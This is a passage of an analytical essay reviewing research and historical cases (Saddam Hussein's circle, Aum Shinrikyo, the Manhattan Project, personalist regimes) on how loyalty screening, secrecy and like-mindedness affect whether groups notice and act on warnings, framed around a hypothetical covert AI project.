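These coders also knew how each decision had ended, but their coding of the hostage rescue offers some reassurance about hindsight bias. The rescue ended in disaster, so a coder working backwards from the result would probably have called it groupthink. An earlier, more casual study by Smith called it groupthink and found all eight symptoms. A coder who has to say which statements fit a group best has less freedom than someone ticking symptoms off a list.

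The match with Janis's classification is weaker evidence than it looks, because historians who wrote about the Bay of Pigs after 1972 could have read Janis, and anyone who coded their books might then have found his theory in them. Ten decisions are also very few for testing a model with so many links, however many books the researchers used.

Schafer and Crichlow re-examined 19 crises for *Antecedents of groupthink* and found that biased leadership and unmethodical procedure also predicted errors. So did overestimating the group, closed-mindedness and pressure towards uniformity, which Janis had treated as symptoms. Those three are less informative as causes, since closed-minded people, for example, would be expected to handle information badly. Neither recent failure nor similarity among the members predicted errors.

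This does not show that homogeneous groups are safe. Homogeneity can predict which groups do badly only if some groups are much more homogeneous than others. The senior officials who advised American presidents between 1947 and 1973 were mostly men of similar education and outlook, and none of these circles was chosen as narrowly as a dictator's. The same problem affects cohesion. Janis's own cases, which made up seven of Tetlock's ten, all involved close groups, so the link in the archives may be weak only because they included too few looser groups for comparison.

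The experimental and archival results on threat also seem to conflict, since Schafer and Crichlow's later study found that a group's situation had very little effect on its decisions. The researchers may have meant different things by "threat". In the experiments by Turner and colleagues, members risked looking incompetent, whereas the archival researchers coded features of an international crisis. A president can face a dangerous enemy without feeling that anyone doubts his advisers' ability. Also, nearly all the archival cases were crises of some kind, which leaves few calm decisions for comparison.

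Studies of working teams give another reason not to diagnose groupthink from a few of its features. Peterson, Owens and colleagues (1998) used a Q-sort to test whether Janis's ideas explained the failures and successes of top management teams at seven large American companies. Some of the successful teams resembled groupthink groups. *The organizational application of groupthink and its limitations in organizations* (1999) reports that, in teams facing crises, Janis's symptoms fell into two clusters, one of which was associated with better performance. Confidence and unity can help a team carry out a good plan, but success can also make a team confident and united, so observing the symptoms at a single point in time does little to establish cause and effect.

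### How well students stand in for a secret team

Rajakumar argues that the experiments failed to support Janis because none of them created the closeness he described. The men around Kennedy or Johnson valued their place in the group, and many had shared responsibility for earlier decisions. A student told she is compatible with three strangers has no such history and loses nothing if they reject her. Rajakumar suggests testing groups that have made decisions together for at least three years.

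This is a fair criticism, but the more realistic experiments don't clearly support Janis. Leana's classmates and Moorhead and Montanari's teams had worked together for months, and in both studies the closer groups held back less. Janis could reply that people who have talked themselves out of their doubts would not know they were censoring themselves. That could explain answers on a questionnaire, but not Leana's result, because she counted the facts that members mentioned.

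Laboratory experiments may also understate the effect of a directive leader. Flowers's leaders were students with no rewards to hand out, and they still narrowed the discussion. Flowers suggested adding the leader's power over the members to Janis's theory. A leader who controls a member's job and her access to a secret project could presumably silence her more easily than a student leader could.

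The evidence suggests that directive leadership narrows discussion and, less firmly, that poor procedure causes bad decisions. The evidence on procedure comes from archival studies, the 2014 experiment and some smaller studies. In 1993, for example, Kameda and Sugimori found that groups decided worse when they had to be unanimous than when a majority was enough. But advising groups to consider every option did little in Callaway and Esser's planned comparison, so a procedure probably helps only if it changes what people do. There is little evidence that cohesion alone causes bad decisions. It may do harm when a group's reputation is under threat, and nobody has shown what many years of shared commitment would do.

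A better study would start with an employer that randomly assigns recruits to long-lasting teams, so that friends don't choose one another. After a few years, the researchers would measure separately how much members liked one another and how committed they were to the work. They would then give each team a realistic decision and give one member a genuine warning sign about the option the team favoured. The researchers would randomly choose which leaders stated their preference first, which leaders controlled members' bonuses, and which teams expected outsiders to see their results. They would record whether the member reported the warning, whether the others believed it and whether the team changed its decision.

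They would also ask that member privately what she believed at the end. If Janis is right, members of close teams should have lost their doubts even when no bonus was at stake. If the incentive view is right, they should still have doubts but hide them when the leader controls the bonus.

Such a study would have to be much larger than any experiment so far. If a warning changed the decision in half of the less close teams but in only 35 per cent of the close ones, researchers would need about 170 teams of each kind to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. They would need still more to find out whether threat or a directive leader makes that difference larger.

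## Do like-minded groups miss what mixed groups catch?

Closeness within a group is different from similarity, so the weak evidence against cohesion doesn't settle whether a group does worse when its members share a background, knowledge or initial preferences. These kinds of similarity don't always occur together. Two engineers from the same university can disagree about whether an AI system is safe, and two people with nothing else in common can both be sure that it is. Screening for loyalty to a cause mostly affects initial preferences, so similarity in those preferences matters most for a covert project.

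### Facts that nobody puts together

A hidden profile is an experimental task whose best answer appears only if members pool facts that each holds alone. Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, illustrate it with three people who must choose between A and B. Seven facts favour A, four favour B, and all eleven are equally convincing. The members know the following:

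| | Facts in favour of A | Facts in favour of B |
|---|---|---|
| Member X | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Y | 1, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Member Z | 1, 6, 7 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| All three together | 1 to 7 | 1 to 4 |

Each member knows three facts in favour of A and four in favour of B, so each sensibly prefers B. If they told one another everything, they would choose A.

Stasser and Titus had two reasons to expect that groups would fail to pool what their members know. People tend to mention facts that support what they already prefer, and a fact three people know is more likely to come up than a fact only one knows. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) points out that members also leave things out because talking takes time and effort.

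Suppose each member has a 50 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows in favour of B and a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact in favour of A. On average, the group will hear 3.5 of the four facts for B and only 2.5 of the seven for A. A member who kept a careful count would now know about 4.2 facts for A, including her own, against four for B. But most of what she heard favoured B, and she may not notice that she already knew all the facts for B. *Metacognitive Myopia in Hidden-Profile Tasks* attributes some of these failures to people's inability to allow for repetition.

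Stasser and Titus tested their prediction on groups of four students, who chose among three imaginary candidates for student president. The best candidate had eight good points, and his rivals had four each. When every student read everything, 83 per cent of the groups chose him. When each student read all his bad points but only two of his good ones, 18 per cent did, even though the researchers had warned the students that others might know things they didn't. Where the information favoured one of the weaker candidates, support for him rose from 61 per cent of the students before discussion to 75 per cent afterwards.

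Many researchers have repeated this result. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision with a hidden profile than when every member had all the information, according to *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*. *‘I’ve Just Been Pretending I Can See This Stuff!’* (Nicholson, Hopthrow and colleagues, 2021) reports from the same meta-analysis that decision quality had a correlation of 0.56 with how much groups brought out their members' private facts, and of 0.25 with how much they concentrated their discussion on those facts.

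With a correlation of 0.56, about 69 per cent of the half of groups that brought out more private facts would make better-than-median decisions, against 31 per cent of the other half. With a correlation of 0.25, the figures would be 58 and 42 per cent. So whether a fact comes out at all seems to matter more than how long the group discusses it. More careful groups might both share more and reason better, which would inflate the correlations, but in these tasks a group can't work out the right answer without the private facts.

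These failures can occur without closeness or fear. Stasser and Titus's students had no leader to please and no careers at stake. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which members had the same goals and were paid for good decisions, yet groups usually chose the inferior option. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, offered members of three-person groups a bonus if all three chose the best job candidate. Only 15 of the 46 unaided groups did so, though the success rate was higher when an AI system guided the discussion. Sceptics can fairly cite these results, since ordinary habits of conversation were enough to make willing people choose badly.

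Secrecy could make these habits more dangerous. If the leaders of a covert project let each engineer see only her own part of the work, they create a hidden profile and forbid the sharing needed to solve it. Córdova and colleagues cite the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001, which found that several agencies each held clues to the plot. Restrictions on sharing information had kept any agency from putting them together.

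Members of Stasser and Titus's successful groups all had the same knowledge, but that knowledge was complete, so their success doesn't show that groups do better when everyone knows the same things. A fairer comparison would be a group of three people who each know only what member X in the table knows. They would have three facts for A and four for B, and wouldn't choose A however frankly they talked. Members with different knowledge have a chance of finding the answer, although they usually don't.

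Groups may waste less of what each member knows if the members know one another. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, asked groups to identify the culprit in a criminal case. Strangers did best when everyone had the same evidence, but groups containing people who knew one another did best when each member had unique clues. Strangers tended to add up their opinions, while familiar people pooled their information. This fits Leana's finding that classmates shared more than strangers did, and suggests that a close group may do better than a group of strangers when its members know different things.

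### When everyone starts with the same preference

Agreement at the outset can stop a group from finding new facts. In experiments reported in *Biased Information Search in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Frey, Lüthgens and Moscovici, 2000), groups made a provisional choice and then picked further articles to read, knowing which side each article took. The more members had preferred the same option at the start, the more strongly the group favoured articles that supported it. Schulz-Hardt and Frey proposed diversity of opinion as a remedy for one-sided searching in *Productive dissent in groups* (2000).

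What a group looks for affects what anyone in it can notice, and noticing is the first of the four steps of a warning. Engineers who all believe a system is safe may choose tests it is likely to pass, and then there would be no worrying result for anyone to suppress.

Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006), in *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, tested whether disagreement helps even when nobody starts out right. Students had to choose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best had seven good points and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. But each student saw only three of the best candidate's good points and all three bad ones, compared with four good and two bad for each rival. The researchers then formed groups of three based on the preferences students had stated privately.

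| Before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All three preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| They disagreed, but nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| They disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |

All 19 groups that received the full information chose correctly, so the task was easy once the facts were out.

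Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average, while groups that agreed talked for 15. The disagreeing groups also mentioned more of the facts, 71 per cent compared with 54 per cent. Members of one agreeing group named their preferences, found that they matched and chose without mentioning any facts. Groups with three different opinions made the right choice no more often than groups with one dissenter against two others.

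The comparison between the first two rows matters most for a team in which everyone is mistaken, but it is shaky, because the difference would not have been statistically significant if one more of the 28 agreeing groups had found the answer. Earlier results were less encouraging. Stasser and Titus gave some groups information that split them between two weaker candidates, and only 12 per cent of those groups chose the best candidate, compared with 24 per cent of the groups whose information favoured a single weaker candidate. In a 2002 experiment by Brodbeck and others, 5 per cent of groups with one dissenter succeeded, compared with none of the groups that agreed. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues reply that both experiments influenced preferences only indirectly, through the information handed out, and that this did not work well. That is a reasonable defence of their own design, but the claim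 that dissent helps when everybody is wrong still depends heavily on one barely significant result.

There is much better evidence that it helps to have a member who starts out right. But the researchers couldn't assign that role at random, so the students who preferred the best candidate despite misleading information may have been better judges than the others, or more stubborn.

Varied opinions make it more likely that a group includes someone who starts out right. When the researchers gave the partial information to other students, 11 per cent preferred the best candidate. If three members form their opinions independently, the chance that at least one starts out right is about 30 per cent, compared with 11 per cent if they always think alike. Based on these figures and the success rates in the table, the independent group has about a 35 per cent chance of choosing the best candidate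 and the like-minded group about 17 per cent, assuming that a group whose members all start out right stays right.

Nicholson and colleagues cite an estimate that almost half of all groups would fail to solve a hidden profile even if members exchanged every fact, because people give more weight to facts that fit their first preference. They also describe an experiment in which people thought better of a partner who mentioned facts supporting the preference they already held. So a speaker who mentions an unwelcome fact can lose some goodwill even among strangers, as the incentive view would predict.

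Groups can partly avoid this by changing the order of discussion. In another experiment that Nicholson and colleagues describe, 40 per cent of groups found the best answer when members exchanged facts before revealing their preferences, compared with 7 per cent when they revealed their preferences first. A leader who starts a meeting with a vote may therefore make a good decision less likely, even if he keeps his own opinion to himself.

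### Real dissenters and appointed ones

If nobody disagrees, a leader can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option. An authentic dissenter, by contrast, believes what she is saying. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared the two in *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (2001). People who heard an authentic dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who heard a devil's advocate, even when the devil's advocate was known to hold the view he had been told to defend.

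The experiment measured how well people thought about a problem, not whether groups made the right choice. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues warn that results about individuals who encounter a dissenting opinion may not apply to groups that debate one. In their own experiment, groups with real disagreement made better choices, but there were no groups with devil's advocates for comparison.

Appointing dissenters only sometimes improves a group's decisions. Waddell, Roberto and Yoon found in 2013 that groups using a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but their members reported more personal friction. In *Information sampling and group decision making*, Greitemeyer, Brodbeck and colleagues had each member argue for a different candidate. This brought out more facts, both shared and private, but according to Nicholson and colleagues it did not improve the decisions.

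Authentic dissent probably works better than appointed dissent. A real dissenter may have doubts because she knows something the others don't, and she has a reason to keep arguing after they answer her first objection. A devil's advocate can stop once he has done what the leader asked, and his colleagues can easily discount his arguments because they know he may not believe them. But an engineer who fears seeming disloyal could use the role to voice her real doubts, which would reduce the penalty that the incentive view emphasises. This would work only if the leader chose someone who had doubts.

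Some other methods work without a dissenter. In a 2001 experiment by Postmes, Spears and Cihangir, groups with a norm of independent, critical thinking solved a hidden profile more often than groups with a norm of consensus. Nicholson and colleagues tested a version of the "premortem", in which members imagine that their decision has already failed and then explain why. Groups that used it in a hiring task shared information better and made better decisions. A premortem seems well suited to loyal members, because explaining an imaginary failure doesn't require anyone to oppose the plan.

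### Variety of background

People from different backgrounds might help a group even if they bring no new facts. In *Is the Pain Worth the Gain?* (2009), Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale gave a murder mystery to groups of three members of the same fraternity or sorority. A fourth person from either the same house or another then joined each group. Groups that an outsider joined were more likely to identify the murderer, although their members were less confident and thought they had worked together less effectively.

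Phillips and her colleagues concluded that outsiders improved the results by changing how existing members behaved, rather than by contributing new ideas. A member who agreed with a stranger against her friends felt uncomfortable and had a reason to work out why they disagreed. If so, a group's satisfaction with its discussions is a poor guide to how well it decides. But the task was short and had a definite answer, and belonging to another student house is a small social difference.

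Studies of working teams give much less reason to expect a large benefit from variety. In *The Relationship Between Team Diversity and Team Performance* (2024), Wallrich and colleagues combined 2,638 results from 615 reports. They looked separately at variety in demographics, in job-related characteristics such as professional training, and in how people think. The average correlation with performance was positive for all three, but each was below 0.1. At a correlation of 0.1, about 53 per cent of the more varied half of teams would perform above the median, compared with 47 per cent of the less varied half. A 2011 meta-analysis by Bell and colleagues found a small positive link between performance and variety in professional function, and small negative links for variety in race and sex.

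These averages could hide benefits in some teams and harm in others. Wallrich and colleagues found that the links were more positive when the work was complex or creative, as it would be in an AI project, but few were large even then.

The small result for cognitive variety casts doubt on the conclusion, drawn from laboratory studies, that a team should just hire people who think differently. The most likely explanation is that most working teams don't face hidden profiles. When the best answer doesn't depend on a fact that only one member holds, different ways of thinking help less and can still cause misunderstandings.

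Singer and Garzino Demo (2026), in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, make a theoretical case for variety in how people think. They rely partly on a mathematical result by Hong and Page, which implies that on a hard enough problem a varied group can be expected to outperform a group of experts. When one member gets stuck, another with a different method can carry on from there. Singer and Garzino Demo also cite the dispute about stomach ulcers. For decades most researchers blamed excess acid, while a few kept working on what turned out to be the correct theory, that bacteria were responsible.

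But Hong and Page's model assumes that members can recognise a better answer when one of them finds it. People in hidden-profile experiments often can't, and engineers might not recognise a correct warning about misalignment either. The ulcer example has the same weakness as Janis's fiascos, since people remember those dissenters because they were right.

On balance, the evidence is stronger for the benefits of differing information and opinions than for those of demographic variety as such. A group can find a flaw only if a member has the relevant fact, and that fact is more likely to come out if somebody already doubts the favoured option. Varied backgrounds may help when they bring different knowledge or make members slower to assume that they agree. But a group of engineers who differed in age, sex and nationality would still lack a doubter if the leader had recruited only people who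 believed that the system was safe.

### Rare and ambiguous warnings

Looking for misalignment is harder than solving a hidden profile. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues told their participants that there was one right answer and that each of them held unique information. The facts were also easy to judge, since everybody could see that a pilot's ability to concentrate for long periods was good. But an engineer looking for misalignment may not know whether an odd test result means anything, or whether there is a fault to find.

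Since most odd results are harmless, researchers would also have to count false alarms. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI systems are misaligned. A like-minded team stops 40 per cent of the misaligned systems and 15 per cent of the sound ones, while a mixed team stops 60 per cent and 30 per cent. The mixed team catches 12 misaligned systems instead of eight, but it also stops 294 sound ones instead of 147. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell two things apart from the readiness to raise an alarm. By its usual measure, the two teams are equally good at telling misaligned systems from sound ones, and the mixed team is only more suspicious. Extra suspicion may be worth the additional false alarms if a missed fault could be catastrophic, but a leader could get the same result by telling the like-minded team to stop systems on weaker evidence.

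To test whether mixed teams catch more faults, researchers could give teams of engineers several weeks of test records from AI systems and plant faults in a few of the records. Some teams would have members with similar backgrounds and others would not. Within each kind, the researchers would vary whether members saw the same records, and they would use a private questionnaire to form some teams whose members all believed the systems were safe and others whose members disagreed about this. They would record false alarms, the faults each team caught, and whether each missed fault went unnoticed, unreported, disbelieved or ignored.

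If teams with varied opinions caught more faults at the same rate of false alarms, a leader who screened members for outlook would lose some ability to detect danger. If they caught more only because they stopped more systems, sound and faulty alike, he could make up for the loss by setting a stricter rule for going ahead, provided he was willing to follow it.

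## What loyalty screening and secrecy add: historical cases

The experiments so far used groups that were not chosen for loyalty and had nothing to hide. Evidence about loyalty screening and secrecy therefore has to come from history, where they usually occur alongside other causes, such as terror, poor training or a leader who won't listen. The cases are useful only as far as we can separate these causes.

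### Saddam Hussein's circle

After the United States and its allies overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, American researchers interviewed dozens of Iraqi officials and read thousands of captured documents. Their study, the Joint Center for Operational Analysis' *Iraqi Perspectives Project* (2006), describes how Saddam feared a coup more than an invasion. He had good reason, since Iraqi officers had overthrown several governments, including one led by his own party. He chose commanders for their loyalty, preferring relatives, and got rid of most of the able ones. He also restricted military exercises, in case one turned into a coup, and limited how much senior officers could socialise. These measures made him safer but weakened his army, the trade-off that Egorov and Sonin modelled.

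At a conference in December 1995, General Raad Hamdani told Saddam that Iraq could not match American air power and should replace its heavy armoured units with light infantry able to fight as guerrillas. Saddam called him a mental hostage of American thinking and said that if Hamdani were right, the officers in the room would have died in the Gulf War of 1991. Other speakers had planned to make similar points, but they became afraid and changed their presentations. The air force had been preparing to report that it would be finished by the end of 1996 for lack of parts and training. About two days after the conference, it reported instead that its capability would grow.

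Everybody there knew that Saddam's punishments could go beyond scolding. In 1982, during the war with Iran, he had asked his ministers for candid advice. The health minister suggested that he step down temporarily, and Saddam had him killed.

An air defence general recalled that officers lied to one another from the first lieutenant up. Even small lies can badly mislead a ruler when each rank adds its own. If a unit is 40 per cent ready for war and each of six officers in the chain raises the figure by a tenth before passing it on, the ruler will read that the unit is 71 per cent ready.

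Saddam's secretary and his son Qusay both acted as mindguards. In December 2002 some commanders of the Republican Guard, Saddam's best troops, decided to tell him the truth about the army. The secretary met them beforehand and told them they must make Saddam happy, so they lied again. When Hamdani, by then a corps commander, objected to the plan for defending Baghdad, Qusay replied that his father had already approved it.

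It is hard to blame much of this silence on screening, because the same terror would have silenced officers chosen for their ability. Saddam also screened inconsistently, since Hamdani went on to command a corps despite his frankness. Screening probably did more harm by keeping commanders from noticing problems they should have reported. A commander who owed his post to kinship and whose men never trained realistically had little chance of finding out how weak his unit was.

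Better reports might not have saved Saddam either. Hamdani's warning reached him, as did one in 1990 from the army's chief of staff, Nizar al-Khazraji, who said Iraq would lose a war over Kuwait. Saddam believed neither man and fired Khazraji. He thought Americans were too afraid of casualties to march on Baghdad, because they had left Vietnam after losing 58,000 men, while Iraq had lost 51,000 in a single battle with Iran. He had also forbidden his intelligence agencies to draw their own conclusions about America from the press, because he considered such analysis his speciality.

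Saddam Hussein made his biggest decisions almost alone. Before invading Kuwait, he consulted only his son-in-law, according to the Joint Center for Operational Analysis. The historian Amatzia Baram writes in the Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* that Saddam told his leadership council four hours before the troops crossed the border. Until then, even a frank council could not have argued against the invasion.

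The generals who told these stories had lost a war and were talking to the victors, so they had reason to present themselves as realists whom a tyrant had overruled. The account of the 1995 conference comes from Hamdani himself. Recordings of Saddam's meetings are better evidence, and they do contain his boasting and his followers' applause.

### Russia's decision to invade Ukraine

Researchers have no comparable archive for President Vladimir Putin's decision to invade Ukraine in February 2022. The best public evidence is a meeting of his Security Council, which Russian television broadcast three days before the invasion. Putin asked the members in turn whether Russia should recognise two breakaway regions of Ukraine as independent. Sergei Naryshkin, the head of foreign intelligence, suggested giving Western governments one last chance. Putin pressed him to speak plainly, and Naryshkin became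 so flustered that he endorsed annexing the regions, which nobody had proposed. The scene suggests senior officials were afraid to hesitate in front of Putin. But the meeting was partly a performance for the cameras, and the members were not discussing a full invasion.

Earlier that month Mikhail Khodaryonok, a retired Russian colonel outside the circle, had warned in a Moscow military newspaper that Ukrainians would resist and that Russia should not expect a quick victory.

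Accounts of what happened in private rely mostly on anonymous sources. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, learned of the invasion only hours before it began. The Washington Post reported in 2022, largely from Ukrainian and Western security officials, that Russia's domestic intelligence service had told the Kremlin to expect a rapid Ukrainian collapse. These accounts are consistent, but the newspapers may have had some of the same sources. Ukrainian officials also had reason to make Russian intelligence look foolish, and Russian insiders had reason to distance themselves from the war.

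It is unclear from the accounts whether the intelligence officers were flattering Putin or believed what they wrote. Foreigners with no reason to fear him made a similar mistake. The director of the American Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that March that he had wrongly doubted Ukraine's will to fight. This makes the Russian misjudgement weaker evidence for the effects of loyalty screening. If the report of Lavrov's exclusion is true, it would be better evidence of what secrecy does, because he was left as unable to object as Saddam's council had been.

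### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo is the closest match to a covert AI project, because a few devoted members ran a secret technical programme inside it. They tried to make biological and chemical weapons, and in March 1995 they released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues reconstructed the programme in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012) with help from key insiders, some of them on death row.

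Shoko Asahara, the leader of Aum Shinrikyo, screened for loyalty by giving high rank to members who proved their devotion through harsh religious training. In 1989 his followers strangled a man who wanted to leave.

The programme's worst technical mistake was to use products that its own members had reason to think were useless. In 1990 they brewed a vast quantity of liquid that was supposed to contain botulinum toxin. Mice exposed to it showed no signs of poisoning, although a few died, which left some doubt. One member slipped into a tank of it, nearly drowned and did not fall ill. They sprayed it in and around Tokyo anyway, and nobody noticed any effect. In 1993 they produced tonnes of liquid containing anthrax bacteria, again without confirming that it was dangerous. At least two senior members suspected that it was not, because people had accidentally breathed it in and stayed healthy.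 They were right, because the bacteria came from a harmless vaccine strain.

Lack of skill largely explains why these weapons failed. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) points out that Seiichi Endo, the head of the biological programme, had trained in viruses rather than bacteria. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* argues that the failure had several causes, any of which would probably have been enough. A group with a 30 per cent chance of clearing each of four hurdles would succeed less than once in 100 attempts. Raising its chance at one hurdle to 90 per cent would still give it only two or three successes.

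Rank and loyalty are better explanations than lack of skill for why members went on using a product after their own tests and accidents suggested that it was harmless. According to Global Security Newswire, leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. They also overruled people below them. In December 1993 one member, Kazuyoshi Takizawa, told his superior, Hideo Murai, that a truck they were converting to spread sarin would catch fire. Murai ordered him to build it anyway. It caught fire during the attack, and the sarin badly poisoned one of the attackers.

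Some members seem to have hidden their doubts from Asahara. One later testified that they all thought his ideas were ridiculous and knew he took them from cartoons and magazines. This fits the incentive view, as expected in a group that killed people for leaving. Others seem to have stopped trusting their own judgement. Tomomasa Nakagawa, Asahara's doctor, became distressed after helping to murder a lawyer and his family. Asahara had him shut in a tiny cell for a month while recordings of sermons played all day, and Nakagawa said this built up his trust. Another member explained that Asahara always assigned several people to a crime, so each assumed somebody else would object if it was wrong.

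Secrecy also did damage. The leaders could keep the work hidden because they did most of it themselves, but Danzig and colleagues found that this cut them off from skills they needed. They also avoided ordering bacteria from official collections, partly because the police might trace the purchase. Secrecy did not cause every failure, though. Their homemade sprayer repeatedly broke down, and they had built it because they did not want to wait two months for a European one.

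The same loyal people did better when they got quick and clear feedback. Danzig and colleagues note that a chemist can check the strength and purity of a product within an hour, while biological products need much more testing. The group's chemists made working sarin in the laboratory, and after the fire the group built a better truck. But its sarin factory, which cost an estimated $30 million, never made any sarin, because the leaders tried to scale up a laboratory process without the necessary engineering skill.

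Loyalty screening probably contributed by giving authority to the wrong people. Endo outranked the group's best chemist, Masami Tsuchiya, and the group allocated resources by rank rather than by a project's merits. How much this mattered is uncertain. Nakagawa is the source for the story of the truck, Endo refused to be interviewed, and Murai, whom the survivors often blame, was murdered in 1995 and could not respond.

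### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project, the American effort to build the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, was also secret, but many of its scientists could argue freely about technical questions. General Leslie Groves, who ran it for the army, wanted people to know only what their own jobs required, but Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb design laboratory at Los Alamos, insisted on a regular colloquium where the scientific staff could discuss the whole problem. Neither man chose scientists for personal loyalty. Groves overruled security officers who objected to Oppenheimer's communist friends, because he thought the project needed Oppenheimer.

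The fear of igniting the atmosphere arose in the summer of 1942, when Oppenheimer gathered a small group of theorists at Berkeley. One of them, Edward Teller, suggested that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. The energy released might heat the surrounding air enough to keep the reaction going until it had consumed the atmosphere. Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to travel across the country to consult his superior, Arthur Compton.

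Another member of the group, Hans Bethe, checked Teller's calculations and soon found unjustified assumptions in them. The reaction could spread only if burning nitrogen released energy faster than the hot gas lost it, mainly as radiation. Bethe concluded that the gas would lose energy faster, so any burning would die out. Teller and two colleagues, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin, expanded the argument in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (1946). They made assumptions that favoured ignition and still found that the reaction would not spread, although they recommended further work.

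Teller could raise an alarming possibility, and a colleague had the skill and freedom to show where he was wrong. But everyone who judged the remaining risk belonged to the project, and that paper came out a year after the first bomb test. Nobody outside the project could say whether the check was good enough for a danger that affected everyone.

The laboratory's response to a discovery in 1944 is better evidence of its openness, because this time the warning was correct. A group led by Emilio Segrè found that plutonium made in reactors split spontaneously far more often than earlier samples had. The bomb the laboratory was planning, which would fire one piece of plutonium at another, would therefore blow itself apart before most of the plutonium could react. Oppenheimer abandoned the design that July and reorganised the laboratory around a different one. Segrè's warning had passed all four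 steps, even though it upset more than a year of work.

Where secrecy did keep people from talking, it created danger. The physicist Richard Feynman recalled in his lecture *Los Alamos from Below* that workers purifying uranium at Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, did not know that uranium dissolved in water could start a chain reaction in much smaller amounts than dry metal. The physicists at Los Alamos knew this but did not know how Oak Ridge stored its uranium. People learned of the danger only because Segrè visited the plant. Feynman may have embellished the story, but it describes a hidden profile created by security rules.

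Free argument also doesn't help when everyone shares the same false assumption. In 1954 Los Alamos scientists expected their Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to explode with the force of about 6 million tons of TNT. The actual figure was 15 million. They had underestimated it because they assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add almost nothing to the explosion. Fallout sickened Pacific islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

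The project's leaders were much less open to moral dissent. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist at Los Alamos, left in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to having a bomb. By his own account, he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and about 70 other scientists in Chicago petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. Oppenheimer opposed circulating the petition at Los Alamos, and Groves delayed it until it could make no difference. But a panel that included Oppenheimer did consider a proposal from other Chicago scientists to demonstrate the bomb first, and advised against it.

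Oppenheimer and Groves welcomed technical warnings because these helped them build a working bomb. Szilard's petition could only hinder them, and they thought scientists had no special competence to decide how to fight a war. A project can therefore be very good at finding technical faults while giving its members almost no chance to question whether it should go ahead.

The Manhattan Project shows that a group working in secret can still correct technical errors. We can't infer from it what loyalty screening would have done, because it differed from Aum in too many other ways. Los Alamos had several of the best physicists in the world and eventually employed thousands of people, and its leaders, unlike Aum's, did not kill anyone for resigning.

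### Personalist regimes and war

Political scientists have looked for the effects of loyal advisers in larger samples by comparing types of dictatorship. In a personalist regime, one person controls policy and appointments, and no party or army is strong enough to restrain him. Such leaders tend to surround themselves with people who depend on them, so personalist rule serves as a rough proxy for loyalty screening.

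Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) compares how often different kinds of government started military disputes after the Second World War. Personalist regimes and military juntas started them more often than democracies did, but civilian dictatorships in which other powerful people could hold the leader to account did not. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), Weeks also found that personalist leaders were more likely to lose their wars.

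An expert interviewed for the Niskanen Center's *Putin's War and Personalist Authoritarianism* gives two reasons why personalist leaders make more mistakes abroad. They purge people who might tell them the truth, and they face little accountability at home, so they can take risks without fearing a backlash. Only the first reason concerns missed warnings. A leader with excellent advisers might still start a reckless war if he expected to keep his job after losing it. Weeks adds another possible reason, that people who rise to the top of personalist regimes are unusually willing to use force. This is a reason to study what leaders know separately from what they do. *The Politics of Dictatorship* (Frantz and Ezrow 2011) does so by giving conflict behaviour and the quality of military intelligence separate chapters.

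*War is Bad Advice*, Radtke's dissertation project, comes closer to measuring loyalty screening. Radtke collected data on 2,052 defence ministers to judge whether they were cronies of the leader. In the early results, personalist regimes were more likely to have crony or fearful advisers, and countries with such advisers were more likely to get into conflicts.

Bad advice could cause a war by hiding a settlement that both sides should prefer to fighting. Suppose two countries dispute territory worth 100, a war would cost each of them 10, and the weaker one has a 30 per cent chance of winning. The weaker country should accept any settlement worth at least 20, and the stronger should be willing to give up as much as 40, so they can make a deal. If flatterers convince the weaker country's leader that his chance is 60 per cent, he will demand at least 50 and no deal is possible. If they convince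 him that it is only 45 per cent, he will still settle for 35, which the stronger country should accept. Flattery can therefore do no harm for years, then rule out a deal once it pushes the leader's estimate above 50 per cent.

Radtke's results do not show that the cronies caused the conflicts. A leader who faces enemies at home and abroad may appoint cronies because he feels threatened, and those enemies might have attacked him whoever his defence minister was. Dictators who avoid realistic training for fear of a coup will tend to have weak armies, which could explain lost wars even if their advisers were honest. These studies are some evidence that screening raises the risk of serious error, but they don't show by how much.

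### Secret successes and secret failures

Historians can compare only the groups they know about, and secret groups usually become known because something went wrong. Suppose secret and open groups both fail 20 per cent of the time, so that of 50 secret groups, 10 fail and 40 succeed. If 80 per cent of the secret failures become known but only 10 per cent of the successes, historians will know of eight failures and four successes, and secret groups will seem to fail 67 per cent of the time.

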